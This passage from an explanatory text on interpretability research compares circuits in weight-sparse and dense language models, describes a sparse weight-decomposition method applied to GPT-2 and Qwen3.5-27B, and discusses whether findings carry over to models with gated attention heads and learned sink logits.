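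Gao and colleagues have some evidence that sparse and dense models nonetheless work in similar ways. Both kinds tend to do badly on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.93 between their losses, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random seeds. Long lists also cause errors in both. Gao and colleagues then trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change in another task had a weaker effect. In both experiments they changed one channel at a time in small models, and they did not test whether the heads have the same thresholds.

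Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid the problem by starting from the dense model. They approximate each of its weight matrices as a product of two sparse ones and look for circuits in the product. After some fine-tuning, this worked for all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 at once. The approximation can still differ from the original model, but the method doesn't involve training a separate network, whose heads might do other jobs.

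The objection is much weaker for learned sink logits and output gates, because large released models now use them. Anyone who wants to understand gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3-Next has to study heads of this kind, and the older findings about first-token sinks in GPT-2 may now be the ones that don't transfer. This reply doesn't apply to softpick or weight-sparse training, which no comparable model has adopted.

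Researchers have only begun to apply circuit methods to these models. Yan and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen3.5-27B, from a family that Fu and colleagues list as gated. Yan's team replaced a single feed-forward matrix and did not examine the attention heads or their gates.
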